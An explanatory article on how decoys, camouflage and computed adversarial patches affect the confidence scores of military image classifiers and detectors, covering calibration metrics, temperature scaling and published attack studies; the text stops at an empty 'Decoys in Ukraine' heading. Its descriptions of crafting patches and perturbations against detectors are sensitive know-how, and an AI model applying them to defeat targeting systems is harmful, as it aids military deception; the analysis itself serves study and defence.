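# Decoys, Camouflage, Adversarial Patches and the Confidence of Military Image Classifiers

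## What does a classifier's confidence score promise?

Armed forces use image classifiers to sort the pictures that drones, satellites and radars collect. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as tank, truck or missile launcher. A detector also marks where the object is in the picture. Both attach a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to each output, and operators or other software use it to decide which outputs to act on, which to pass to an analyst and which to ignore. Soldiers hid and faked equipment long before classifiers existed, but their nets, dummy vehicles and painted hulls must now mislead classifiers as well as human observers. A deceiver is anyone who alters or stages a scene or image to mislead a classifier.

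Confidence scores can be badly wrong even when no one is trying to deceive the classifier. In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program had done well on images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given images from a second sensor that viewed several missiles from almost straight above. On these it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was about 90 percent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

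The recogniser failed after the sensor's angle changed, and Simpson blamed the people who had supplied "the wrong training data". HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* also attributes the failure to the change of vantage point, but the sensor and the number of missiles changed in the same step, so the test cannot separate their effects. Defense One gives neither the number of images nor how the team arrived at 90 percent, so the case illustrates a problem but does not measure it. Defense One also calls the result a reminder of how vulnerable such systems are to spoofing. That may be true, but nobody tried to spoof the recogniser in this test.

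Air Force Times was still citing the story in 2026, in an article on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform. The article also cited Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures don't show whether Maven's confidence scores also fell when its accuracy did, which an operator needs to know.

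### From raw outputs to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each label on its list. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function is usually used to turn them into scores. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the program outputs "tank" with a confidence score of 0.84.

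The three numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that nothing in the arithmetic makes them match how often the classifier is right. In its example, a network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1, and a correction had to move them towards the middle. Softmax also divides the full 1 among the listed labels whatever the image shows, which is one reason a strange object can receive a high score.

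A detector must also distinguish objects from the background that fills most of any picture. The detector in *You Only Look Once* (2015), the paper that introduced the widely used YOLO family, gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object and how well the box fits it. The detector multiplies this score by the class probability to get the final score. With an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "tank", the final score is 0.72. If something in the scene lowers objectness to 0.3 without changing the class probability, the final score falls to 0.24.

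The detector reports nothing that scores below its detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first box appears on the operator's screen. In the second case the operator gets no sign of the tank, not even a low score. Lowering the threshold enough to show the tank would also show the many rocks and sheds that, like it, score 0.24.

YOLOv8, a later design, has no objectness branch, as *Fracture Detection in Pediatric Wrist Trauma X-ray Images Using YOLOv8 Algorithm* (2023) describes in adapting it to medical images. Its class scores indicate both whether an object is present and what it is, and the detector treats a region as background when all of them are low. To hide a vehicle from such a detector, a deceiver has to lower the vehicle's class score.

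### Calibration, and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between scores and results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *c* between 0 and 1,

P(label is right | score = *c*) = *c*.

When a classifier is calibrated, 80 percent of the outputs it scores at 0.8 should be right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that any single output is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 is always off by 0.3 or 0.7 for one image. Over ten images with that score, seven correct labels make the classifier perfectly calibrated. A score of 0.9 on a particular truck is therefore informative about that truck only if its image belongs to the same population as the images used to measure calibration.

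Scores rarely repeat exactly, so testers sort outputs into bins, for instance all scores from 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of correct labels against its average score. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, so a large gap could come from only a few images.

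Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the absolute difference between accuracy and average score, multiply by the bin's share of all outputs, and add up the results:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

Take a test with 1,000 outputs, 600 of them at a score of 0.95 and 400 at 0.60.

| Score | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of outputs | Contribution |
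|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05. The classifier is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between them because it uses the absolute value of each gap. Comparing only the mean score, 0.81, with the overall accuracy, 0.80, would have hidden the problem almost completely.

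The ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If Simpson's 90 percent was a mean score, the Air Force recogniser had an ECE of at least 0.65 on the new images. Guo and colleagues found that values of 0.04 to 0.10 were typical for the uncorrected networks they tested on standard data.

Lane lists seven weaknesses of ECE, some of which matter a good deal for military use. A classifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If 60 percent of test images show tanks, a program that outputs "tank, 0.60" for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which images show tanks. ECE also tends to shrink as the test set grows, so the same model tends to look worse on a small military test set than on a large commercial one. Standard ECE covers only the top label, although the second may matter more. For example, "tank 0.7, ambulance 0.2"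 calls for a different decision from "tank 0.7, truck 0.2".

Averaging also hides rare failures. If the example above included ten more images, showing a vehicle type the classifier was not trained on, and it mislabeled all ten with 0.95 confidence, the ECE would rise only from 0.050 to 0.059. A reader would not guess from that figure that the classifier was confidently wrong about every image of that vehicle type.

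### Correcting the scores

Guo and colleagues compared older and newer networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The confidence scores of LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, were close to its accuracy. ResNet-110, with 110 layers, was more accurate but much more overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 percent. In their explanation, a large network that already labels nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident in those answers, and it keeps doing so after its confidence has stopped matching its accuracy on new images.

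Guo and colleagues proposed a remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax step. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the tank's score from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit the correct labels on a held-out set of images. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on ResNet-110, and from 5.5 to 1.9 percent on a 152-layer network with ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the images for training, for fitting *T* and for testing all come from the same distribution.

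The 2017 finding that neural networks are overconfident is now partly out of date. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer designs are underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its scores were too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. As the team corrupted the images more severely, the newer networks' calibration without scaling often improved. This improvement is hardly reliable, because it came from accuracy falling towards scores that had been too low.

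Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of EVA, another of the newer networks, at the two highest levels of corruption, where its ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction. A temperature that suits clean photographs had raised confidence scores that should have stayed lower. Hekler and colleagues also tested four kinds of medical image, on which the designs ranked differently than on ImageNet. None of these collections resembles drone or radar imagery of armoured vehicles, so a military user can adopt the method but not the numbers.

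### One model, one set of data

Every calibration figure applies only to the model and data used to measure it. For detectors, it also depends on what counts as a correct detection. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) counts a detection as correct if the label matches and the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than a set amount. *Beyond Classification* (2023) lists the choices that go into such a figure, including the confidence threshold, the required overlap and the number of boxes the detector returns.

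These choices change the result a great deal. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied infrared detectors on drones, which look for people who fill less than a thousandth of the picture. The usual overlap test divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and the usual pass mark is 0.5. If the predicted box is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically, a target of 32 by 96 pixels passes with about 0.87, while a person of 4 by 12 pixels fails with 0.30. Zhang and Su replaced this test with a measure of the distance between the boxes that does not penalize small targets in this way. Among detections that had failed on overlap and had no rival object nearby to match, 83.8 percent now counted as correct. The images and confidence scores were the same, so whether a score of 0.8 meant "right eight times in ten" depended on how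 a correct detection was defined.

Detector calibration has a larger gap. It uses precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, so it ignores objects that the detector never reports. A detector can be well calibrated on what it reports and still miss half the vehicles in the field. Zhang and Su repeat a criticism by Kuzucu and colleagues that the common ways of evaluating detectors neglect these misses.

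A detector's confidence scores and miss rate can both change on new data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), on detectors used across different kinds of imagery, notes that researchers usually study calibration on familiar data. On other data it often breaks, leaving detectors overconfident or underconfident by amounts that vary with class and object size. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews experiments in which engineers tuned thresholds on one collection of street scenes and kept them for another, where one detector erred mainly by missing objects. In another experiment, with artificial fog, recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately than in clear air. Neither keeping the old thresholds nor recalibrating the scores guarantees a particular miss rate under new conditions.

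Military image recognition has a close parallel to the Air Force case in synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes by day or night and in any weather. On MSTAR, a public set of these images covering ten military vehicles, deep networks score about 99 percent under the standard test. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) used a newer and much larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, trained recognisers on 14 combinations of viewing angle, and tested them on the angles left out. Accuracy depended on the distance to the nearest training angle, not on the number of training angles. This supports the reading that angle alone could have made the Air Force program fail, though the experiment measured accuracy and doesn't show how confidence scores behaved.

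### What a deceiver can do, and what comes out

So far the data changed by accident. A deceiver changes them on purpose, and can do so in several ways.

A decoy is an object that imitates a target, such as an inflatable tank or a dummy launcher. Camouflage alters the look of a real target with nets, branches, paint or covers that also disguise its heat. Both were first meant to fool people, and neither requires knowledge of the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a newer technique that changes an image by computing which small pixel changes would raise or lower a model's score, applying them, and repeating until the output is wrong. An adversarial patch is a printable pattern made this way and confined to one area, which a crew could fix to a roof or a hull.

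A classifier can report a false object, as when it mistakes a decoy for a tank. It can also give a real object the wrong label or miss it entirely. The first two errors come with a score, and if the score is high, the result is a confident error. A missed object has no score for an operator to doubt. People who alter real objects to deceive a classifier usually try either to hide them or to have them labelled as something harmless.

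The same kind of deception can cause different errors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected web photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral covers. Most were ground-level close-ups, and the vehicles remained plainly visible but were hard to tell apart by type. Drone crews in Ukraine have trouble detecting targets at all. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in the article on Maven that Air Force Times also carried, that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are under camouflage. That is a practitioner's estimate, and viewing distance probably explains much of the difference between the two cases.

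Computed patterns are often meant to hide objects. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) optimises a printed pattern to lower a detector's objectness score and reports the relative drop. That drop doesn't show whether the detector missed the vehicle. If the score falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still displays the vehicle.

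### What the deceiver knows

A deceiver needs a model to compute a pattern against. In a white-box attack, the deceiver has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the deceiver cannot see inside the target and can only query it, or build a pattern on another model and hope that it transfers. Researchers call anything in between gray-box access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer between models under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

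White-box results show the most a pattern can do, but an army will rarely have white-box access to an unfamiliar enemy system. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed boat under different levels of access, counting only images in which the detector had found the boat without the patch. With white-box access, the patch made a small YOLO detector miss 6 of 33 boats and a larger one miss 8 of 35. Against a detector of a different design that was not used to make the patch, the miss rate was 5 to 8 percent. Under black-box access, it peaked at 16.7 percent. The paper warns against interpreting single-digit differences because there were so few images. The patch did not make a detector assign the boat to a harmless class under any of these conditions.

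Knowing the model is different from knowing the defence. An adaptive deceiver knows the defence and designs the deception around it. In the boat study, a radar watches the same water as the camera. When the patch hides the boat from the camera, the radar still tracks it, and a simple check flags the track because no camera detection matches it. A deceiver who knew every weight of the camera model but didn't know about the radar check would trigger it. One who knew about the check would also have to remove the radar track, or get the camera to report a harmless vessel, which the patch in that test never did.

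## Why can a deceived classifier be sure rather than doubtful?

Deceptive images often leave a classifier's score high or even raise it. They would do less harm if they always lowered it, because operators could then send low-scoring images to an analyst. The high scores come partly from softmax, the step that turns the network's raw outputs (logits) into scores, and partly from the network itself.

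### A score with no "none of these"

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a classifier outputs 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, the tank gets a score of 0.94. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same score because the gaps are the same, even though all three logits are much lower. An object that looks very little like a tank, and even less like a truck or a bus, can therefore score as high as a real tank. The score estimates how likely "tank" is on the assumption that the object is a tank, a truck or a bus. A grain silo is none of these, but the classifier has no fourth class for other objects.

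The score also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the first set to 8, 2 and 0 raises the tank's score from 0.94 to 0.997, even though there is no new information about the object and the order of the labels and the proportions between the logits are unchanged. Temperature scaling with a *T* of 2 would restore the 0.94, but an engineer who fitted *T* on ordinary images cannot know that the logits for this image are twice their usual size.

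Some detectors, including YOLOv8, can give every class a low score at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested how much this helps in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever any digit scored above 0.5. With softmax, the error rate was 98.35 percent and the average score on the errors was 0.928. When they scored each digit separately, the error rate fell to 68 percent, but the average score on the errors was still 0.879. Softmax increased both figures, but the network produced large logits for noise even without it.

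### Why logits grow far from the training data

Many image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For a given image, each unit is therefore either on or off. For each pattern of on and off units, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the space of all possible images divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

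*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) works out what this implies for unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a steadily increasing number α moves the image along a straight line, away from the training data. The network's linear regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually enter one it never leaves. In that region a single formula applies, and the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α.

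If the weighted sums in that last region are 4, 1 and 0 at α = 1, and we ignore the constants, the top score is 0.94. It rises to 0.997 at α = 2 and 0.9999 at α = 3. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every starting image the top score approaches 1 as α grows, provided that no two labels have identical weights in the region. They consider this condition very weak, and an ordinary trained network would probably meet it.

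Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because with a *T* of 2, α only has to be twice as large to reach the same score. Rejecting low-scoring images doesn't help either, because the deceptive images score high.

Some kinds of network do not have this fault. Radial basis function (RBF) networks score an image by its distance from stored examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that the scores become nearly equal across the labels when an image is far from all of those examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested a small RBF network on altered digits, it got 55.4 percent of them wrong, but its average score on those errors was only 0.012, compared with 0.606 on unaltered digits. One would want a military classifier to have such low confidence in its errors. But RBF networks generalise poorly to new images, and when the team tried to train deeper versions that resisted alteration, the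 networks had high error even on the training set.

### The objection from bounded pixels

Cameras can't record unlimited brightness, and pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so α can't grow forever. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the point. The practical question is whether a valid image can push the classifier's confidence above an operator's threshold, which might be 0.9 or 0.95.

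Hein and colleagues tested this on four networks, trained separately on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network's top score reached 0.999, then clipped those values to the valid range. Depending on the network, between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the resulting images still scored above 0.95.

The scaling factors were often large, with a median of 1.5 for MNIST but 28.1 for SVHN. If the noise was spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 28 pushes about 96 percent of the values past the upper limit, and cutting them back to that limit leaves an almost white image with a few darker specks. The SVHN network, which was trained to read house numbers, would have labelled this image as a digit with a score above 0.95.

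Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, started with noise and adjusted it in 100 small steps to raise the score of a chosen label, keeping every pixel within the valid range. The score reached 100 percent for all ten MNIST digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used three networks for each collection, two of which other researchers had trained to resist small perturbations. Those two also gave 100 percent, though a few of the digits made using one of them were almost legible.

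The objection that pixels are bounded holds up much better against random noise than against images that someone has adjusted to score high. Goodfellow and colleagues used normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its values were outside the range of an MNIST image. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within the range and smoothed it, and their MNIST network gave it an average top score of 0.463. The two networks also differed, so the comparison is rough.

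All these images were digital files no more than 32 pixels wide, and they went straight into the network. Someone trying to deceive a drone in the field is further limited by having to put an object in front of its camera.

### The early demonstrations

Researchers had been documenting confident errors for several years before Hein and colleagues published their proof. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a network relabel a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this happens because networks are too simple, in the sense that they behave too much like plain sums. Many other explanations attributed it to the networks' extreme complexity.

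They argue that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a classifier sums 100,000 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01. An attacker shifts every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, in whichever direction raises the sum. Each shift adds only 0.00007, but together they add 7. If the classifier rated two labels equally likely before, a gap of 7 gives one of them a score of 0.999. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by about 0.02. This is why networks can withstand a lot of ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern that someone has computed.

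Goodfellow and colleagues then tested the idea on real networks. On MNIST, they shifted pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. A simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9 percent of the altered images, with an average score of 0.793 on the errors. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4 percent, but with an average score of 0.976. On CIFAR-10, with smaller shifts, the error rate was 87.15 percent and the average score on the errors was 0.966. Training on altered images reduced the deeper network's error rate on altered MNIST images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but its average score on the remaining errors fell only to 0.814.

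Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from images that contained no object. Their search kept the highest-scoring image so far for each label, altered it at random, and replaced it whenever an altered copy scored higher. The search needed only the network's scores, not its weights. On MNIST, half the images scored at least 0.9999 within 200 rounds, and none of them looked like a digit.

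The method worked less well on ImageNet. When the search changed individual pixels, the median score after 20,000 rounds was only 0.216, although images for 45 of the 1,000 labels reached 0.99. A version that produced regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median of 0.881 in 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's scores on natural photographs. Many of these patterns contained a fragment typical of the label. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background but did not otherwise resemble a ball.

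Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its labels, while real photographs that fit a label fill only a small part of that label's region. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "baseball" region, far from the border with any other label, and still look nothing like a photograph of a baseball. They thought a model that also estimated how common an image is might resist such images. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried one model of that general kind on altered digits, and it misclassified 97.5 percent of them.

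The search had most trouble with cats and dogs, which ImageNet splits into many breeds. One of Nguyen and colleagues' two explanations is that a pattern resembling one breed also raises the scores of similar breeds, and softmax divides the total among them. The same would apply to a military list of labels. If a classifier has a single label for tanks, logits of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus give a top score of 0.94. If it has labels for three types of tank, with logits of 4, 3.8 and 3.7, and the truck and bus logits stay the same, the top score for the same object falls to 0.38. A low score on a detailed list may therefore only mean that the classifier cannot tell two tanks apart, and having few labels to choose from may be enough to produce a high score.

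To supply the missing label, Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with an extra class for "fooling images" and ran the search again. This made no difference on MNIST, even after 15 rounds of retraining, but on ImageNet the median score fell from 0.881 to 0.117. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern generator into the new class, so it had probably learned to recognise the generator's style. That helps against a deceiver who keeps using that style, but gives little reason to expect protection against one who changes it.

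*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced the printed patch, which extended attacks on classifiers from image files to physical objects. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the network VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with a score of 0.97. When they placed a computed sticker on the table, the network labelled the new photograph "toaster" with a score of 0.99, although the banana was still in full view. VGG16 gives the whole picture one label, so when the sticker raised the toaster's logit far enough, the banana's score fell to 0.01 or less. The example is a single pair of photographs and gives no success rate. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, Brown and colleagues computed the patch over many images, positions and transformations so that it would work in scenes they had not used.

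*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the same principle to a solid object. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern, and a classifier trained on ImageNet labelled it "rifle" from all the randomly chosen viewpoints shown in the paper. The classifier labelled a turtle without the pattern correctly nearly 100 percent of the time. The experiment showed that a designer can allow for camera movement in advance, at least for a small object under the conditions tested. Before then, it was reasonable to doubt that computed images would still work once the camera moved. Printed patterns on vehicles seen from the air face harder conditions, and field results vary a good deal.

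### Strange by accident and strange by design

Hein and colleagues ran ordinary, random and computed images through the same four networks, so their results can be used to compare images that are strange by accident with images designed to deceive. They made the computed images by changing each pixel value in a noise image by up to 0.3 to raise its top score, whichever label received it. The table shows the average top score.

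| Images | MNIST network | SVHN network | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own test images | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.949 | 0.751 |
| Random noise | 0.463 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.614 |
| Noise adjusted to raise the score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adjusted noise, after training against it | 0.162 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.013 |

Unfamiliar images that were not designed to deceive usually received lower average scores, but the size of the drop varied widely. The CIFAR-10 network gave house numbers an average score of 0.800 and photographs of classrooms 0.738, though none of its ten labels fits either. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the network's own test images also accepted 78.3 percent of the house numbers and 66.7 percent of the classrooms. These results are consistent with the Air Force recogniser's misplaced confidence.

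All of the adjusted noise passed that threshold. On CIFAR-100, practically every adjusted noise image scored higher than every real photograph, so an operator who trusted the highest scores most would have selected the noise.

The last row of the table shows that training can prevent high scores on noise. Hein and colleagues trained the networks to spread their scores evenly across the classes when shown noise, including the nearby variants they found that produced the highest scores. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. The training did much less for unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 network's average score on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764 both before and after. A decoy is designed to look like a real target, so it is more like those photographs than like noise.

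An accident may push the logits in any direction, but a designer can choose how confident the wrong output should be. In one of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues kept adjusting each image until the score for the chosen label reached 0.9999, although the label had changed long before that. Hein and colleagues likewise made a high score the stated goal of their procedure.

With two labels, the classifier's score for the wrong label depends on how far that label's logit exceeds the other's. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a gap of 9.2 gives 0.9999. A deceiver who only wants the wrong label needs a gap just above 0, but a larger gap leaves room for losses. Suppose that printing, haze and a poor viewing angle together reduce the gap by 3. A pattern designed for a gap of 4.6 keeps 1.6, and its score drops to 0.83. A pattern designed for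 9.2 keeps 6.2 and still scores 0.998. The score on a deceptive image therefore depends on the gap that its designer wanted and could achieve under the conditions, not on the share of ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly at that score.

A designer can achieve less without access to the model. Nguyen and colleagues computed images against one ImageNet network and showed them to another with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. About 64 percent received the same label from both, and about 97 percent of those scored higher on the first network. When the two networks had different designs, only 17 to 21 percent received the same label. A deceiver without access to the enemy's model can therefore expect a smaller margin than planned, and sometimes no deception at all. Deceivers also don't always want a high score. Someone hiding a vehicle from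 a detector wants a low one, and some attacks change the score without changing the label.

### Image-text models

Many newer systems replace the fixed list of labels with written descriptions. The best known is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. It converts a picture and each description, such as "a photo of a tank", into vectors of length 1, and measures the picture's similarity to each description on a scale from −1 to 1. It then divides each similarity by a small temperature and applies softmax across the descriptions. Users can change the descriptions without retraining the model, but softmax still compares only the ones they supply.

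Because CLIP's image and text vectors have a fixed length, brightening an image cannot increase its logits indefinitely, unlike the logits in the proof by Hein and colleagues. The limit is still high enough for a small difference in similarity to produce a confident answer. With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.30 for "tank" and 0.25 for "truck" become logits of 30 and 25, which give "tank" a score of 0.993.

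Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, tested whether CLIP becomes less certain when someone tampers with the image. They used 16 image collections and three white-box attacks, each changing pixel values by no more than 1/255 of the brightness range. CLIP's average accuracy fell from about 64 percent to below 6 percent under every attack. The team measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its scores across many labels and low when it concentrates them on one. On most of the collections, entropy fell under attack, so CLIP looked more certain even though it was wrong far more often.

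The newer design had not removed the problem that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014. Hekler and colleagues found that several recent networks were underconfident, but they did not test images computed to mislead, so their finding is not reassuring here. Lu and colleagues retrained CLIP so that its scores on altered images stayed close to its scores on the originals. This largely restored the expected pattern of lower confidence on altered images than on clean ones, and raised accuracy under attack to between 30 and 33 percent. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 54 percent, so a military user would get worse results whenever nobody had tampered with the image.

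Two of the 16 collections, one of satellite images of land use and one of medical tissue slides, were very different from the everyday photographs CLIP was trained on. Lu and colleagues report the highest uncertainty on these two, so CLIP was less certain when the subject matter was unfamiliar. Their attacks only altered existing pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how CLIP scores unrecognisable images with no real object in them, like those Nguyen and colleagues made.

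## How confident are classifiers when they see a decoy?

An army can deceive a classifier with an inflatable tank, without computing anything or altering a pixel. The drone's camera works properly and gives the classifier an accurate picture of an object with a turret, a gun barrel and tracks. The label "tank" fits that picture but is wrong, because the object can't drive or shoot. According to US military doctrine quoted by Robitaille (2025) in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, a decoy may be meant to deceive the enemy's surveillance devices as well as to mislead the people who evaluate what those devices record.

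Ordinary training prepares a classifier badly for decoys. In a typical collection of military photographs, every object that looks like a tank is a tank, so training rewards a network for responding to turrets and tracks but not to the seams or air valves that would reveal a decoy. These flaws may barely affect the classifier's score, even when they are plain in the picture.

### Identical images get identical scores

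A classifier's score depends only on the image and how the system processes it, so a decoy and a real tank that produce identical images must get the same score. If the tank scores 0.94, so does the decoy. Temperature scaling changes both scores by the same amount, and a threshold of 0.95 rejects both objects. A second network might score the image differently, but it would still give both objects the same score.

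Even two photographs of the same object differ, so distinguishing decoys from targets depends on differences that remain visible despite distance and weather. A flaw 40 centimetres wide is eight pixels across if each pixel spans 5 centimetres of the object, but less than one if each spans 50 centimetres. An analyst might easily spot a decoy in video from a low drone but be unable to spot it in a coarser satellite image.

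Often only some decoys can be told apart from real tanks in pictures. Suppose a classifier sees pictures of 50 tanks and 50 decoys, and a seam shows on 15 of the decoys while the other 35 look just like tanks. The best possible classifier identifies the 15. It can't sort the remaining 85 pictures, and since 50 of them show tanks, it does best to call them all real. It is then right on 65 of the 100 pictures, and neither a larger network nor more training would raise that figure. A calibrated score for "real tank" on the 85 ambiguous pictures would be 50 ÷ 85, or 0.59, and it would fall if the enemy put out more decoys.

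Engineers could add a "decoy" label and train on photographs of dummies. Robitaille lists texture, shadows and irregular geometry as clues that image recognition can use, and expects AI to get better at it, citing a company, SubSea Craft. The extra label would help wherever the flaws are visible. But the network would be limited to the kinds of decoy in its training set, much as the extra class that Nguyen and colleagues added for fooling images seems to have learned the style of one image generator. Decoys in Ukraine vary a lot. The Croatian daily Večernji list, in *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026), describes units that build crude decoys from scrap, small workshops that make dummy vehicles and weapons, and foreign firms that sell some of the most convincing ones.

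### Scores on miniature vehicles

No published test in English, Swedish or Norwegian seems to give a detector's score on a full-size dummy vehicle. Chinese journals may contain one, and armies that run such tests have good reason to keep the results secret. A classifier's response therefore has to be inferred from indirect evidence, the closest of which involves scale models.

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), which deals with aerial and satellite imagery, tested physical attacks at a scale of 1:400, at which a 40-metre aircraft is 10 centimetres long. The team trained 20 detectors, recorded the average confidence they gave to 18 aircraft, and counted any aircraft that scored below 0.2 as unrecognised. This is a strict standard for the attacker, since according to the paper detectors usually have a threshold of around 0.45. The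 experiment makes sense only if the detectors recognise untreated miniatures fairly well, because an attack can't lower a score that is already near zero.

A second experiment went the other way, from miniatures to real vehicles. Pichler, Hueber and Hennequin (2022), in *Investigating sanitized and controlled image dataset to train deep convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on pictures of miniature military vehicles because photographs of real ones outdoors are hard to collect. Their first results showed that such networks could detect and classify real vehicles in the field. The networks had seen only miniatures, so the features they learned from them were evidently enough to recognise real vehicles.

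This makes it likely, though not certain, that a network trained on real vehicles would recognise a good miniature. The network might rely on mud, rust or worn paint, which a miniature may lack. Miniatures can also have crisp edges and correct proportions, while inflatable decoys tend to bulge.

The evidence suggests that a well-made decoy, seen from too far away for its flaws to show, would score about as high as the vehicle it imitates. It could even score higher. A crew hides a real tank under nets and branches but wants the enemy to find the decoy, so the camera may get a clearer view of the decoy. An operator who worked through detections from the highest score down might then reach the decoys first.

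A classifier's confidence is harder to predict when the decoy is crude, and depends partly on the list of labels. A classifier with a single "tank" label may still give a rough dummy a high score, while one with labels for several types of tank may split the score between two of them, leaving both low. A real tank seen through haze could get the same low scores.

### Decoys in Ukraine

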